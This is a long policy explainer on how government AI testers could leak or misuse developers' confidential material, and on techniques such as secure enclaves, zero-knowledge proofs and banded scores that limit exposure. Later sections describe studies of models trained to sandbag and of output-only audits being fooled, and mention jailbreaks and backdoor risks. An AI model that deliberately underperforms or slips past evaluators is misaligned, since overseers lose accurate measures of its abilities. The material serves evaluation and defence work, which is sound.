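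The official statement closest to this fear is a memorandum President Trump signed in February 2025. It threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules designed to transfer American companies' money or intellectual property to a foreign government or its "favored domestic entities". It concerned the regulation of American companies in general and didn't mention model testing.

### What discourages governments from doing it

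Britain would risk losing access to American models if it were caught passing on secrets. UK AISI costs about $80 million a year, and most of its testing depends on developers' cooperation. If discovery would waste three years of that budget and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected cost of a leak is $24 million. Britain would gain from a leak only if it were worth more than that. A very good training method might be worth that much, but UK AISI may not have one.

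The threat of losing access to models deters individual officials less than it deters UK AISI as a whole. An official whose career depends on the success of the government's investments could gain from a leak, while most of the harm would fall on UK AISI. The threat also does little to discourage subtler help, because developers may not notice it.

Developers can refuse to cooperate with testers in Britain, where testing is voluntary. Their threat to refuse is much weaker in the EU and China, where refusing may lead to fines or force them to leave the market.

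A leak could also lead to lawsuits and a trade dispute, which gives the EU further reasons for restraint. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions in retaliation for EU rules on American technology firms. Mistral could therefore lose American customers because of a leak meant to help it.

Rapid AI progress also offers some protection, because launch dates and most safeguard weaknesses soon lose their value. But a ministry planning where to invest over the next five years needs to know which problems the leading companies keep failing to solve, rather than this month's secrets. An evaluator that has tested their models for years may know those problems better than anyone.

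## What confidentiality rules bind government evaluators

American, European and British rules all bar government testers from publishing a document that a developer gave them in confidence. They restrict how officials use the document inside government much less, and few clearly cover the conclusions a tester draws from it.

Cedar, the fictional developer whose safeguards stopped a jailbreak that worked on its rivals' models, gives a government evaluator a ten-page description of those safeguards, marked confidential. The description explains that a second model rereads each suspicious conversation from the beginning, and it includes the score at which the system blocks a request. After two weeks of tests, an official writes in a one-line note that rereading the whole conversation works and checking single messages doesn't. A competitor would pay for that note even though it contains none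 of Cedar's text.

### The Trade Secrets Act

If Cedar gives the description to CAISI, the main rule is the *Trade Secrets Act*, section 1905 of the federal criminal code. It forbids federal employees to disclose what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, unless the law authorises the disclosure. A tester would break it by emailing the description to a friend at a rival company or explaining the method over lunch. Because the act covers anything that "concerns or relates to" trade secrets, it might cover the official's note too.

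The act applies to every federal employee, so an NSA analyst who got the description from CAISI would have the same duty. But it doesn't clearly stop CAISI from giving the description to another agency that needs it for official work. It also doesn't list contractors' employees, so the agency has to bind them by contract. Its opening words, "being an officer or employee", suggest that the duty ends when a tester resigns. After that, the Economic Espionage Act still makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this will harm the owner. That act exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies.

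Section 1905 restricts disclosure but doesn't mention use. Prosecutors must show that the defendant disclosed confidential information, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual. An official who uses Cedar's description to decide which research to fund has disclosed nothing. Section 1902, which covers unpublished government information that could affect crop prices, is stricter because it forbids officials to speculate on the information as well as to leak it.

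Federal ethics rules fill part of this gap. They forbid employees to use non-public information to further their own or anyone else's private interests, so a tester couldn't use it to short a rival's shares or advise a friend's start-up. The rules don't prevent employees from using it to plan a subsidy, because that is official business.

### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask an American agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. In many cases, courts used to require evidence that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

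The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, but left open whether the assurance is necessary.

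Cedar's description would easily pass this test if CAISI had promised to keep it private. A 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee harm from releasing it or if another law forbids release. The Trade Secrets Act forbids the release of most Exemption 4 material, so CAISI would have little freedom to publish the description.

The agency would normally have to tell Cedar about a request and let it object. The Commerce Department treats a company's confidentiality marking as expired after ten years unless the company has justified a longer period. After that, the marking no longer helps Cedar show that the document is confidential, though expiry doesn't make the document public.

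The official's note fits Exemption 4 less well because CAISI wrote it rather than obtaining it from Cedar. Agencies can use the exemption for their own documents when these would reveal what a company submitted, but a test score or a general lesson might not. CAISI could instead rely on Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations for up to 25 years, or on Exemption 1 if the note is classified. Both exist to protect the government's interests, so Cedar couldn't rely on either to keep the note secret if officials later decided to publish it.

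### Cooperative research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results. NIST used such agreements to enrol members of its AI safety consortium in 2024. It has announced CAISI's testing agreements with developers but apparently hasn't published their terms, so outsiders can't tell whether they are of the same kind.

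If Cedar had one of these agreements, the law would forbid the government from disclosing the confidential information Cedar supplied. It would also let NIST protect the results of the joint work for up to five years, if those results would have been confidential had they come from Cedar. This second rule is the American rule that most clearly covers the official's note, but NIST may choose not to apply it. Even if NIST did, a lesson learned in September 2026 would lose the protection by September 2031 at the latest.

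The agreement can add further duties. Typical terms exclude information that is already public or that the government developed independently, and give the company time to review a draft publication. They often also limit use of the information to the agreed research. That limit would help Cedar most, depending on how the agreement describes the research. Officials can't use the information to plan a subsidy if the stated purpose is "evaluating Cedar's model", but they probably can if it is "advancing American leadership in AI".

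### The protections in Executive Order 14409

A developer that submits a model under the June order is supposed to get further protection. The Federal Register text subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, followed by the words "protection, use, and nondisclosure". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, applies those last words to all four subjects. Under that reading, the requirements would limit how officials use any confidential material. The words could instead apply only to intellectual property, which would make the limit on use much narrower.

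The order leaves the details to the framework, which the White House finished by its 1 August deadline but hasn't published. People briefed on it described some of its security measures to Axios, but the published accounts mention no limits on use.

| Protection named in the order | What it could mean for Cedar's description | What people briefed on the framework described |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only named officials may read it | Review by various officials instead of one office |
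| Cybersecurity | Officials keep it on isolated computers | High-security storage for models |
| Insider risk | The agency records who opens it | Limits on employees' access; detailed logs |
| Intellectual property | Cedar keeps all rights to its method | Nothing reported |
| Use | Officials may use it only to test the model | Nothing reported |
| Nondisclosure | Officials may not show it to outsiders | Nothing reported |

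The order's protections apply when a developer gives access to a covered frontier model. Cedar might hand over its description earlier, while officials are still deciding whether the model is covered, and the order lists no protections for that. The order also directs agencies to share their classified assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Officials probably mean to show each developer only its own results, but the order doesn't limit them to that.

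The order also doesn't create any right that a developer could enforce against the government or its staff. Officials still have to follow it as an instruction from the president, who can change it at any time. A signed agreement based on the framework might bind the government more firmly, but it isn't public whether developers sign one.

On 30 October, the government refused a request for the framework from Protect Democracy, a non-profit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. It has to cover which models qualify, how early access works and the protections, so it probably leaves many details to other documents.

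One of the government's reasons was Exemption 1, which covers classified information. In August, a White House official had implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, saying that officials didn't need to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. The framework could have been classified later, since an agency can classify a document even after someone has requested it.

Officials also withheld 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access. They relied partly on Exemption 4, because the names came from confidential customer lists. Developers have therefore already given the White House information that would help a competitor's sales team. Exemption 4 helps officials keep those lists from the public, but it doesn't restrict how officials use them.

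The government's refusal also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets agencies use the threat information that companies share under it only for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths. Agencies generally can't use it to regulate a company's lawful activities. An unfixed weakness in Cedar's safeguards might qualify as threat information, and the description might be covered too, since the act also covers defensive measures. But Congress wrote the act with ordinary computer networks in mind.

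The act also lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. When Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) was filed on 1 September, the act was due to expire again at the end of that month unless Congress extended it. Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected.

### Who has seen the American framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that the companies asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

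Officials then went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. Campus Technology lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft. Shortly before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. For the three that had commented on the draft, "the details" presumably meant those of the final version.

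*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller companies and developers of open models were generally left out. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would get the details. A small developer may therefore have to decide whether to take part before it knows how officials would protect its documents. Some in the industry worry that such companies will stay out, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

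Five Democratic senators asked on 3 August for a public framework, and said the administration could put any secret parts of its reply in a classified annex. In September, 28 organisations made a similar request in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), and accepted that some portions might have to stay secret. The confidentiality terms probably don't need to be secret, since publishing a rule that officials may use a developer's documents only for testing, for example, would reveal nothing about any model.

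### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

Cedar has less choice in the European Union, where the AI Office can demand the description. Since August 2025, Article 78 of the AI Act has required the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. This requirement also covers any outside experts the Office appoints.

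Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. American agencies often have the opposite duty, because federal law requires them to keep official records until an approved schedule allows the records to be destroyed.

Article 78's exceptions preserve authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so they can still share a good deal with each other. Suppose a Dutch regulator is investigating a recruitment tool built on Cedar's model and can't get the information it needs. Under Article 75, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The Dutch officials must then keep that information confidential too.

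The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an arrangement with those regulators guarantees adequate confidentiality. Another exception, from EU trade secrets law, covers cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

The Commission can refuse a journalist's request for the description to protect Cedar's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can normally refuse on this ground for up to 30 years, and it can extend that period. Officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave.

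Article 78 does not expressly limit officials to using information for the purpose for which they obtained it, although the duty to delete implies a similar limit. EU competition law expressly states that the Commission may use information it collects in a competition investigation only for the purpose for which it acquired it. A similar sentence in the AI Act would have made it much easier to tell whether an official could use Cedar's description when planning grants for European start-ups.

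### Confidentiality and official secrets in Britain

The developer would give UK AISI the description voluntarily, under an agreement whose terms aren't public. Such agreements may have little legal force. The government's July 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which covers sharing technical information with the institute, is expressly not legally binding.

But English law imposes a duty of confidence on anyone who receives information that they should realise is confidential, even without a contract. The duty covers unauthorised use as well as disclosure. In 2016 the Supreme Court applied it to the tax authority after an official talked to journalists about a promoter of film investments. The court held that when a public body receives confidential information in the course of its duties, it generally may not use that information for other purposes. Cedar is therefore better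 protected against internal use in Britain than under the Trade Secrets Act or Article 78.

Intelligence agencies are a large exception. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give MI5, MI6 or GCHQ information to help it carry out its functions without breaching a duty of confidence. The agency may then use that information for any of its other functions. GCHQ's purposes include protecting Britain's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad, which could include an American developer's plans. There is no public evidence that GCHQ has used test results this way, but UK AISI's promise of confidentiality wouldn't legally prevent it.

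Section 41 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that someone else supplied in confidence, so it would protect Cedar's description but perhaps not a note that UK AISI wrote itself. Section 43 could protect both, because it exempts information whose disclosure would be likely to harm a company's commercial interests. Officials can rely on Section 43 only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and the exemption lapses after 30 years.

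The Official Secrets Act 1989 adds criminal penalties for damaging disclosures about security, intelligence, defence or international relations, and for disclosures likely to lead to crimes. It applies to contractors and former officials too. Disclosing an unfixed weakness that would help someone hack a bank might fall under the Act, but describing safeguards that work might not.

The National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to disclose a trade secret without authority on behalf of a foreign power or to benefit one. An official who gave Cedar's description to a British start-up wouldn't break that law but would almost certainly break the duty of confidence.

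### Use inside government

The rules are strictest about the kind of leak that is easiest to notice:

| What an official does | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes Cedar's description | Forbidden unless another law authorises it | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Usually a breach of confidence |
| Gives it to an intelligence agency | Usually possible for official work | Article 78 doesn't clearly settle it | Expressly allowed |
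| Uses it to decide which research to fund | No general ban | No express ban in Article 78 | Probably forbidden if Cedar supplied it only for testing |
| Tells a rival that rereading conversations works | Possibly forbidden | Possibly forbidden | Possibly forbidden |

Officials may have good reasons to use test results for something other than testing. Three days after the June order, President Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The people choosing those models would want to know how the NSA rated them. The Commerce Department, which restricted two Anthropic models that month, would want to know whether a model is dangerous. A ban on using results for anything but testing would also stop testers from warning a health ministry that a new model can break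 into hospital computers.

Governments could instead list the permitted uses, as the 2015 cybersecurity act does. They might allow CAISI to pass on evidence of a serious threat but not to use a developer's documents to set industrial policy. Such a list would work better for documents than for the conclusions officials draw from them, because officials would still remember what they learned after returning the documents.

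The European Court of Justice considered this problem in a 1992 case about Spanish banks. It held that national authorities couldn't use information from a Commission investigation as evidence in their own cases. But they could take the information into account when deciding whether to open a case, since they didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia". An official who knows that Cedar's method works is in much the same position when a start-up applies for money to try something similar.

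Many companies' nondisclosure agreements address this by defining confidential information to include any notes and analyses that the recipient bases on it, which would clearly cover the official's one-line note. Some technology companies also add a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember without looking at the documents. Cedar would want the broad definition, but an evaluator might well ask for a residuals clause, since its staff can't test the next company's model as if they had never seen Cedar's. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has said publicly which of these terms, if any, its agreements contain.

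## How to test a model while revealing less

A developer that doesn't trust confidentiality rules can limit what testers see. Several methods allow testing while hiding the model's weights, its design or the evaluator's questions. These methods protect files and numbers well but do much less to protect the conclusions testers draw.

### The Royal United Services Institute's framework

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, published a framework that matches kinds of access to kinds of risk. Hurel and colleagues developed it through three workshops and consultations, which involved 39 experts in all. They list seven risks:

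- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy of the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone leaks sensitive material by mistake.
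- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the test ends.

The framework's matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the authors thought the risk didn't apply:

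| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High |

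Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. They call their risk ratings indicative, and most of their real-world examples don't involve outside testing. The closest example to outside testing is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

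The framework, which Google supported, doesn't cover government regulators, so its matrix leaves out officials who receive results legitimately and then use them to plan subsidies or export controls. It does rate evaluation results as a medium risk for capability reconstruction, because they show what a model can do and how its development is going.

### Restricted interfaces and on-site testing

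Evaluators can study a model's internals without getting its weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend structured access, in which evaluators work through a restricted interface on the developer's servers.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is deliberately failing hacking tasks. The tester sends 1,000 prompts, half of which include an instruction to fail. The developer's server runs the model on them, records its activations and trains a detector to tell the two halves apart. The tester gets back only the detector's accuracy and its scores on new prompts. If the server also returned the activations, the tester could learn the model's width by counting the numbers in each activation vector.

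Testing through tools that the developer builds hides the model's weights and architecture from the evaluator, but the developer still sees every prompt, and a tester with a new idea may have to wait for a new tool. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard set of tools and a checkpoint that limits what leaves the system. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the tools.

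A limit on how much data can leave protects weights much better than it protects ideas. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte if each weight is one byte. If a test may export only 1 gigabyte, a thief can take at most 0.1 percent of the weights. But the model's width, which is a single number, would fit easily within that limit, and so would the official's one-line note about Cedar's safeguards.

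Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, where they read documents in a supervised room and use the company's computers. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. The documents never leave the building, so nobody can steal them from the evaluator's archive. But the testers still remember what they read, and the developer can watch them work. A government also couldn't normally take classified questions into an ordinary office.

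On-site work can reveal things that a remote test can't, such as whether staff follow the company's safety rules. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

### Rounding or withholding log-probabilities

A developer can hide a model's width by withholding log-probabilities, but this makes rare behaviour much harder to measure. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. The log-probabilities of that answer's tokens add up to about −9.2, so an evaluator who can ask for them can measure that chance with one query. An evaluator who sees only text would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the answer once or more.

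As a compromise, the developer can round each log-probability to one decimal place, which changes the probability of each token by at most about 5 percent. Over a 50-token answer the errors partly cancel out, and the estimate for the whole answer is typically off by about 20 percent. That is accurate enough to tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 1,000 risk. Rounding also makes the pattern that reveals the model's width harder to see, though a tester with enough prompts might still find it.

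The developer could instead return only the total score for an answer the evaluator specifies. An evaluator could still get the whole list of scores by asking about one-token answers one at a time. The developer would need to read the evaluator's queries to catch this.

### Why evaluators hide their tests

Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions secret, because leaked questions can end up in a model's training data. If a model can solve 40 percent of 200 tasks, but 20 of the tasks leak and it memorises the answers, it will score 46 percent. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of this kind of contamination in about half of the 31 models it examined.

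A government may also need to keep its questions secret for security reasons. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, officials need realistic questions and correct answers, and both may be classified. Even a list of topics could show a spy which attacks the government fears most.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Developers usually address it by promising not to keep logs of the test. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that such promises have long kept test questions confidential. But all three work for Google, and an evaluator can't easily check whether a developer has kept its promise.

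### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how an evaluator and a developer can use one to test a model without showing each other their secrets:

1. One side rents a suitable computer from a cloud provider and starts the enclave with software that both sides trust.
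2. The chip produces a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built in. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expected. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer sends in the model's weights and code, and the evaluator sends in its questions and scoring code, all encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out. An automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
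5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them. It then shuts down.

If it works, the evaluator never sees the weights, the developer never sees the questions, and the cloud provider sees neither. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume it won't conspire with the cloud provider.

The arrangement also leaves the developer without logs of the questions and answers, so it can't tell whether an evaluator is collecting material for distillation. The developer could protect itself by capping the number of questions or by agreeing with the evaluator that only scores may leave the enclave. A scores-only rule, however, would prevent the evaluator from reading the answers to find out why the model failed.

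### The 2024 and 2026 trials

The non-profit OpenMined, which makes software for such tests, ran the first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that both sides used stand-ins for their real secrets. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, and UK AISI provided five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test.

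In the trial, the researcher running the test could see the model's architecture, and according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could see UK AISI's evaluation code. The trial therefore showed that a company and a government body could agree on a joint test, but it did not show that the method would protect a frontier model's secrets.

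The first test with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, which came from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

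Those guarantees depended heavily on trust in Google. Its engineers couldn't remove all the proprietary code from the model's software, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google also supplied the computer and the service that signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI was in effect relying on one part of Google to keep its questions from another. That is still safer than typing the questions into Google's ordinary interface, but a government with classified questions would probably want an independent cloud provider and verifier.

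The model was also small enough to run on one chip. Frontier models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model, according to the report on the 2024 trial. Even so, government interest is growing. NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that meet the security needs of both developers and data owners. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an update on recent security changes to its frontier evaluations and the remaining work.

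### How much enclaves slow a test down

The reports on both trials put the slowdown from an enclave at under 5 percent, but that figure comes from the chip maker Nvidia, not from the trials. Independent measurements vary widely. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research, reports a delay of under 1 percent for a model with 32 billion parameters and long prompts. Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves, found much larger delays in some conditions on newer chips (*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, 2026).

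The most relevant figures for evaluators come from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, which used a UK AISI tool to read a model's activations inside an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, reports the results.

| Task in the enclave | Slowdown | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Answering long prompts, 32-billion-parameter model | Under 1% | Hazy Research |
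| Writing text, software adapted for enclaves | As little as 1% | Verma and Drean |
| Writing text, ordinary software | About 30% to over 100% | Verma and Drean |
| Training a model further | 18–32% less work done in the same time | Verma and Drean |
| Running GLM-5.1, a 744-billion-parameter model | 7% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| Running GLM-5.1 while reading its activations | 33% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |

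The results differ because an enclave barely slows calculations on the AI chip. Most of the delay comes from encrypted traffic between the chip and the computer's main processor. Software normally limits this traffic by recording a long sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. A tool that reads activations can't use the recording, so the processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions for each token.

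Most of the delay comes from using the tool to read the activations. In one comparison, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool, 3.5 times as long. Running the tool inside an enclave increased the time by another 38 percent, to 2.168 seconds.

A 38 percent delay would extend a ten-day test to about two weeks, which matters to an evaluator who has the model for only a week. But Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time. A developer and an evaluator could save more time by completing both before the model is ready than by using faster chips.

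### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to prove that they differ without telling him which is red. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. A friend who was only guessing would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

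A developer could use the same idea to prove a test result. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to specific model weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the evaluator's questions and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave the reported answers, or only that the score was below 50 percent. The evaluator can check the proof without having the weights.

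This hides the weights, and if necessary the exact score, from the evaluator, but the developer still sees the questions. The proof also can't show that the developer used the prompts that bring out the model's best performance, or that the model it later releases has the same weights as the one tested.

The main obstacle is computing time. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, could generate a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 20,000 short answers would take about 200 days on one machine, and frontier models are far larger.

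### Separate teams and deletion dates

An evaluator can also limit leaks with an information barrier, which bars the people testing one developer's model from seeing another developer's documents or discussing the two models with that developer's testers. This would stop a tester from carrying one company's methods to another, but it requires more staff. If an evaluator has five biology experts and five developers to cover, each team gets one expert and has no second expert to check that person's work.

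A version with fewer drawbacks would separate only the most sensitive material. Every tester could use the same questions and see the scores, but only Cedar's team could read how Cedar's safeguards work. Officials would still get a fair comparison, though it would remain a target for spies.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts, and a ban on collecting the model's answers in a form suited to distillation. A deletion date for documents helps only if it covers backups and copies sent to other agencies. American agencies often have to keep official records, so a developer might do better to let testers read its documents on its own system than to hand them over and ask for their return.

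Delaying publication protects information that soon loses its value. If the evaluator waits until a model is on sale, its report can't reveal the launch date or give competitors an early warning. It can wait longer to publish details of a weakness that hasn't been fixed. However, buyers may have to choose a model before they can read the results.

### How much a banded score hides

An evaluator could publish a broad band instead of an exact score. Suppose it calls a result low below 25 percent, medium from 25 to 49, high from 50 to 74 and very high from 75. These are the hacking scores of the three fictional developers' previous and new models:

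| Developer | Exact scores | Exact change | Bands | Change that fits the bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 58% to 62% | 4 points up | High to high | 24 points down to 24 up |
| Birch | 36% to 60% | 24 points up | Medium to high | 1 to 49 points up |
| Cedar | 41% to 45% | 4 points up | Medium to medium | 24 points down to 24 up |

The exact scores show Alder that Birch has almost caught up and is improving six times as fast. The bands show only that Birch has moved up to the same band as Alder. Alder can't tell whether Birch gained 1 point or 49, so it doesn't learn Birch's rate of progress, which would help a competitor most.

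Information theory measures how much a test result reveals in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A result with *N* equally likely values carries log₂ *N* bits. A test with 200 tasks has 201 possible scores, so an exact score carries about 7.7 bits. Reporting only which of four bands the score falls in carries 2 bits, and a pass-or-fail result carries 1.

These figures exaggerate the benefit of banding because much of the detail in an exact score is noise. With a margin of error of seven points, a score of 62 percent means the model's true score is probably between 55 and 69 percent. The band "high" means it is probably between about 43 and 81 percent, a range less than three times as wide.

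Bands also protect less when a report covers many subjects. Ten subjects with four bands each give over a million possible profiles, so a competitor might still identify an unnamed model by its profile, much as exact scores can reveal which models UK AISI's code names refer to.

Reporting only pass or fail reveals the least, but it can mislead when a score is close to the limit. If the limit for release without extra safeguards is 50 percent, a model that scores 49 passes and one that scores 51 fails, even though the difference is too small for the test to measure reliably. Officials who decide on a model's release should therefore get the exact score and its margin of error, while other agencies could get the band the score falls in.

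### What limited access costs in rigour

Evaluators who can see less are more likely to miss something dangerous. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that testers who see only outputs can try only a small share of possible inputs, tend to find the problems they thought to look for, and may misjudge why a model gave an answer.

Later experiments support much of this. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues studied models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous knowledge. The best methods could look successful when testers only asked questions, but 16 steps of further training could undo them. How well such tampering worked on a model also helped predict how easily new kinds of prompts would get past its defences.

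UK AISI researchers and others ran a more direct test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them. Methods based only on outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods based on the model's internals were more promising but not reliable. Further training worked best at restoring the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose, so it could lead to false accusations.

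Seeing more of a model therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer. These two experiments are the strongest argument for letting evaluators train a model further, which is a form of the access that Hurel and colleagues rate as riskiest. A developer can reduce that risk by running the training on its own servers and deleting the altered model afterwards, and it doesn't have to reveal its training data or architecture.

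*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure systems can make such access possible. It also notes a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in use. Brundage and colleagues found that access to models' internals remains very limited and at the developer's discretion.

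Hiding the evaluator's tests also has a drawback, because the developer is less able to catch errors in them. If a faulty tool makes a model fail half its tasks, a developer that can see the transcripts may notice. In a double-blind test, the developer sees only a low score, or nothing at all, and officials may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. The evaluator could reduce this risk by first running a few harmless practice tasks that both sides can see.

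### Leaks that no technical method stops

An enclave can hide a model's weights from an evaluator, but the evaluator will still learn if the model is very good at hacking, because that is the purpose of the test. A zero-knowledge proof can reduce the result to "above 50 percent", but even that may be all a trade ministry needs to know. Encryption also can't control what an official does with the result after reading it.

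Developers share much of what they tell evaluators outside any test system. An engineer may explain in a meeting why a safeguard failed, and a tester who hears the explanation may join a competitor two years later. Even a request to book a test shows that a new model is nearly ready.

Technical methods are most useful against the theft of weights, transcripts and test questions. For Cedar, the best protection against a note about its safeguards may be to let the evaluator attack them first without a description. The evaluator would be told how they work only if the attacks left a question that the explanation would answer. With this approach, the evaluator might miss a weakness that it would have found on the first day by reading the documents.
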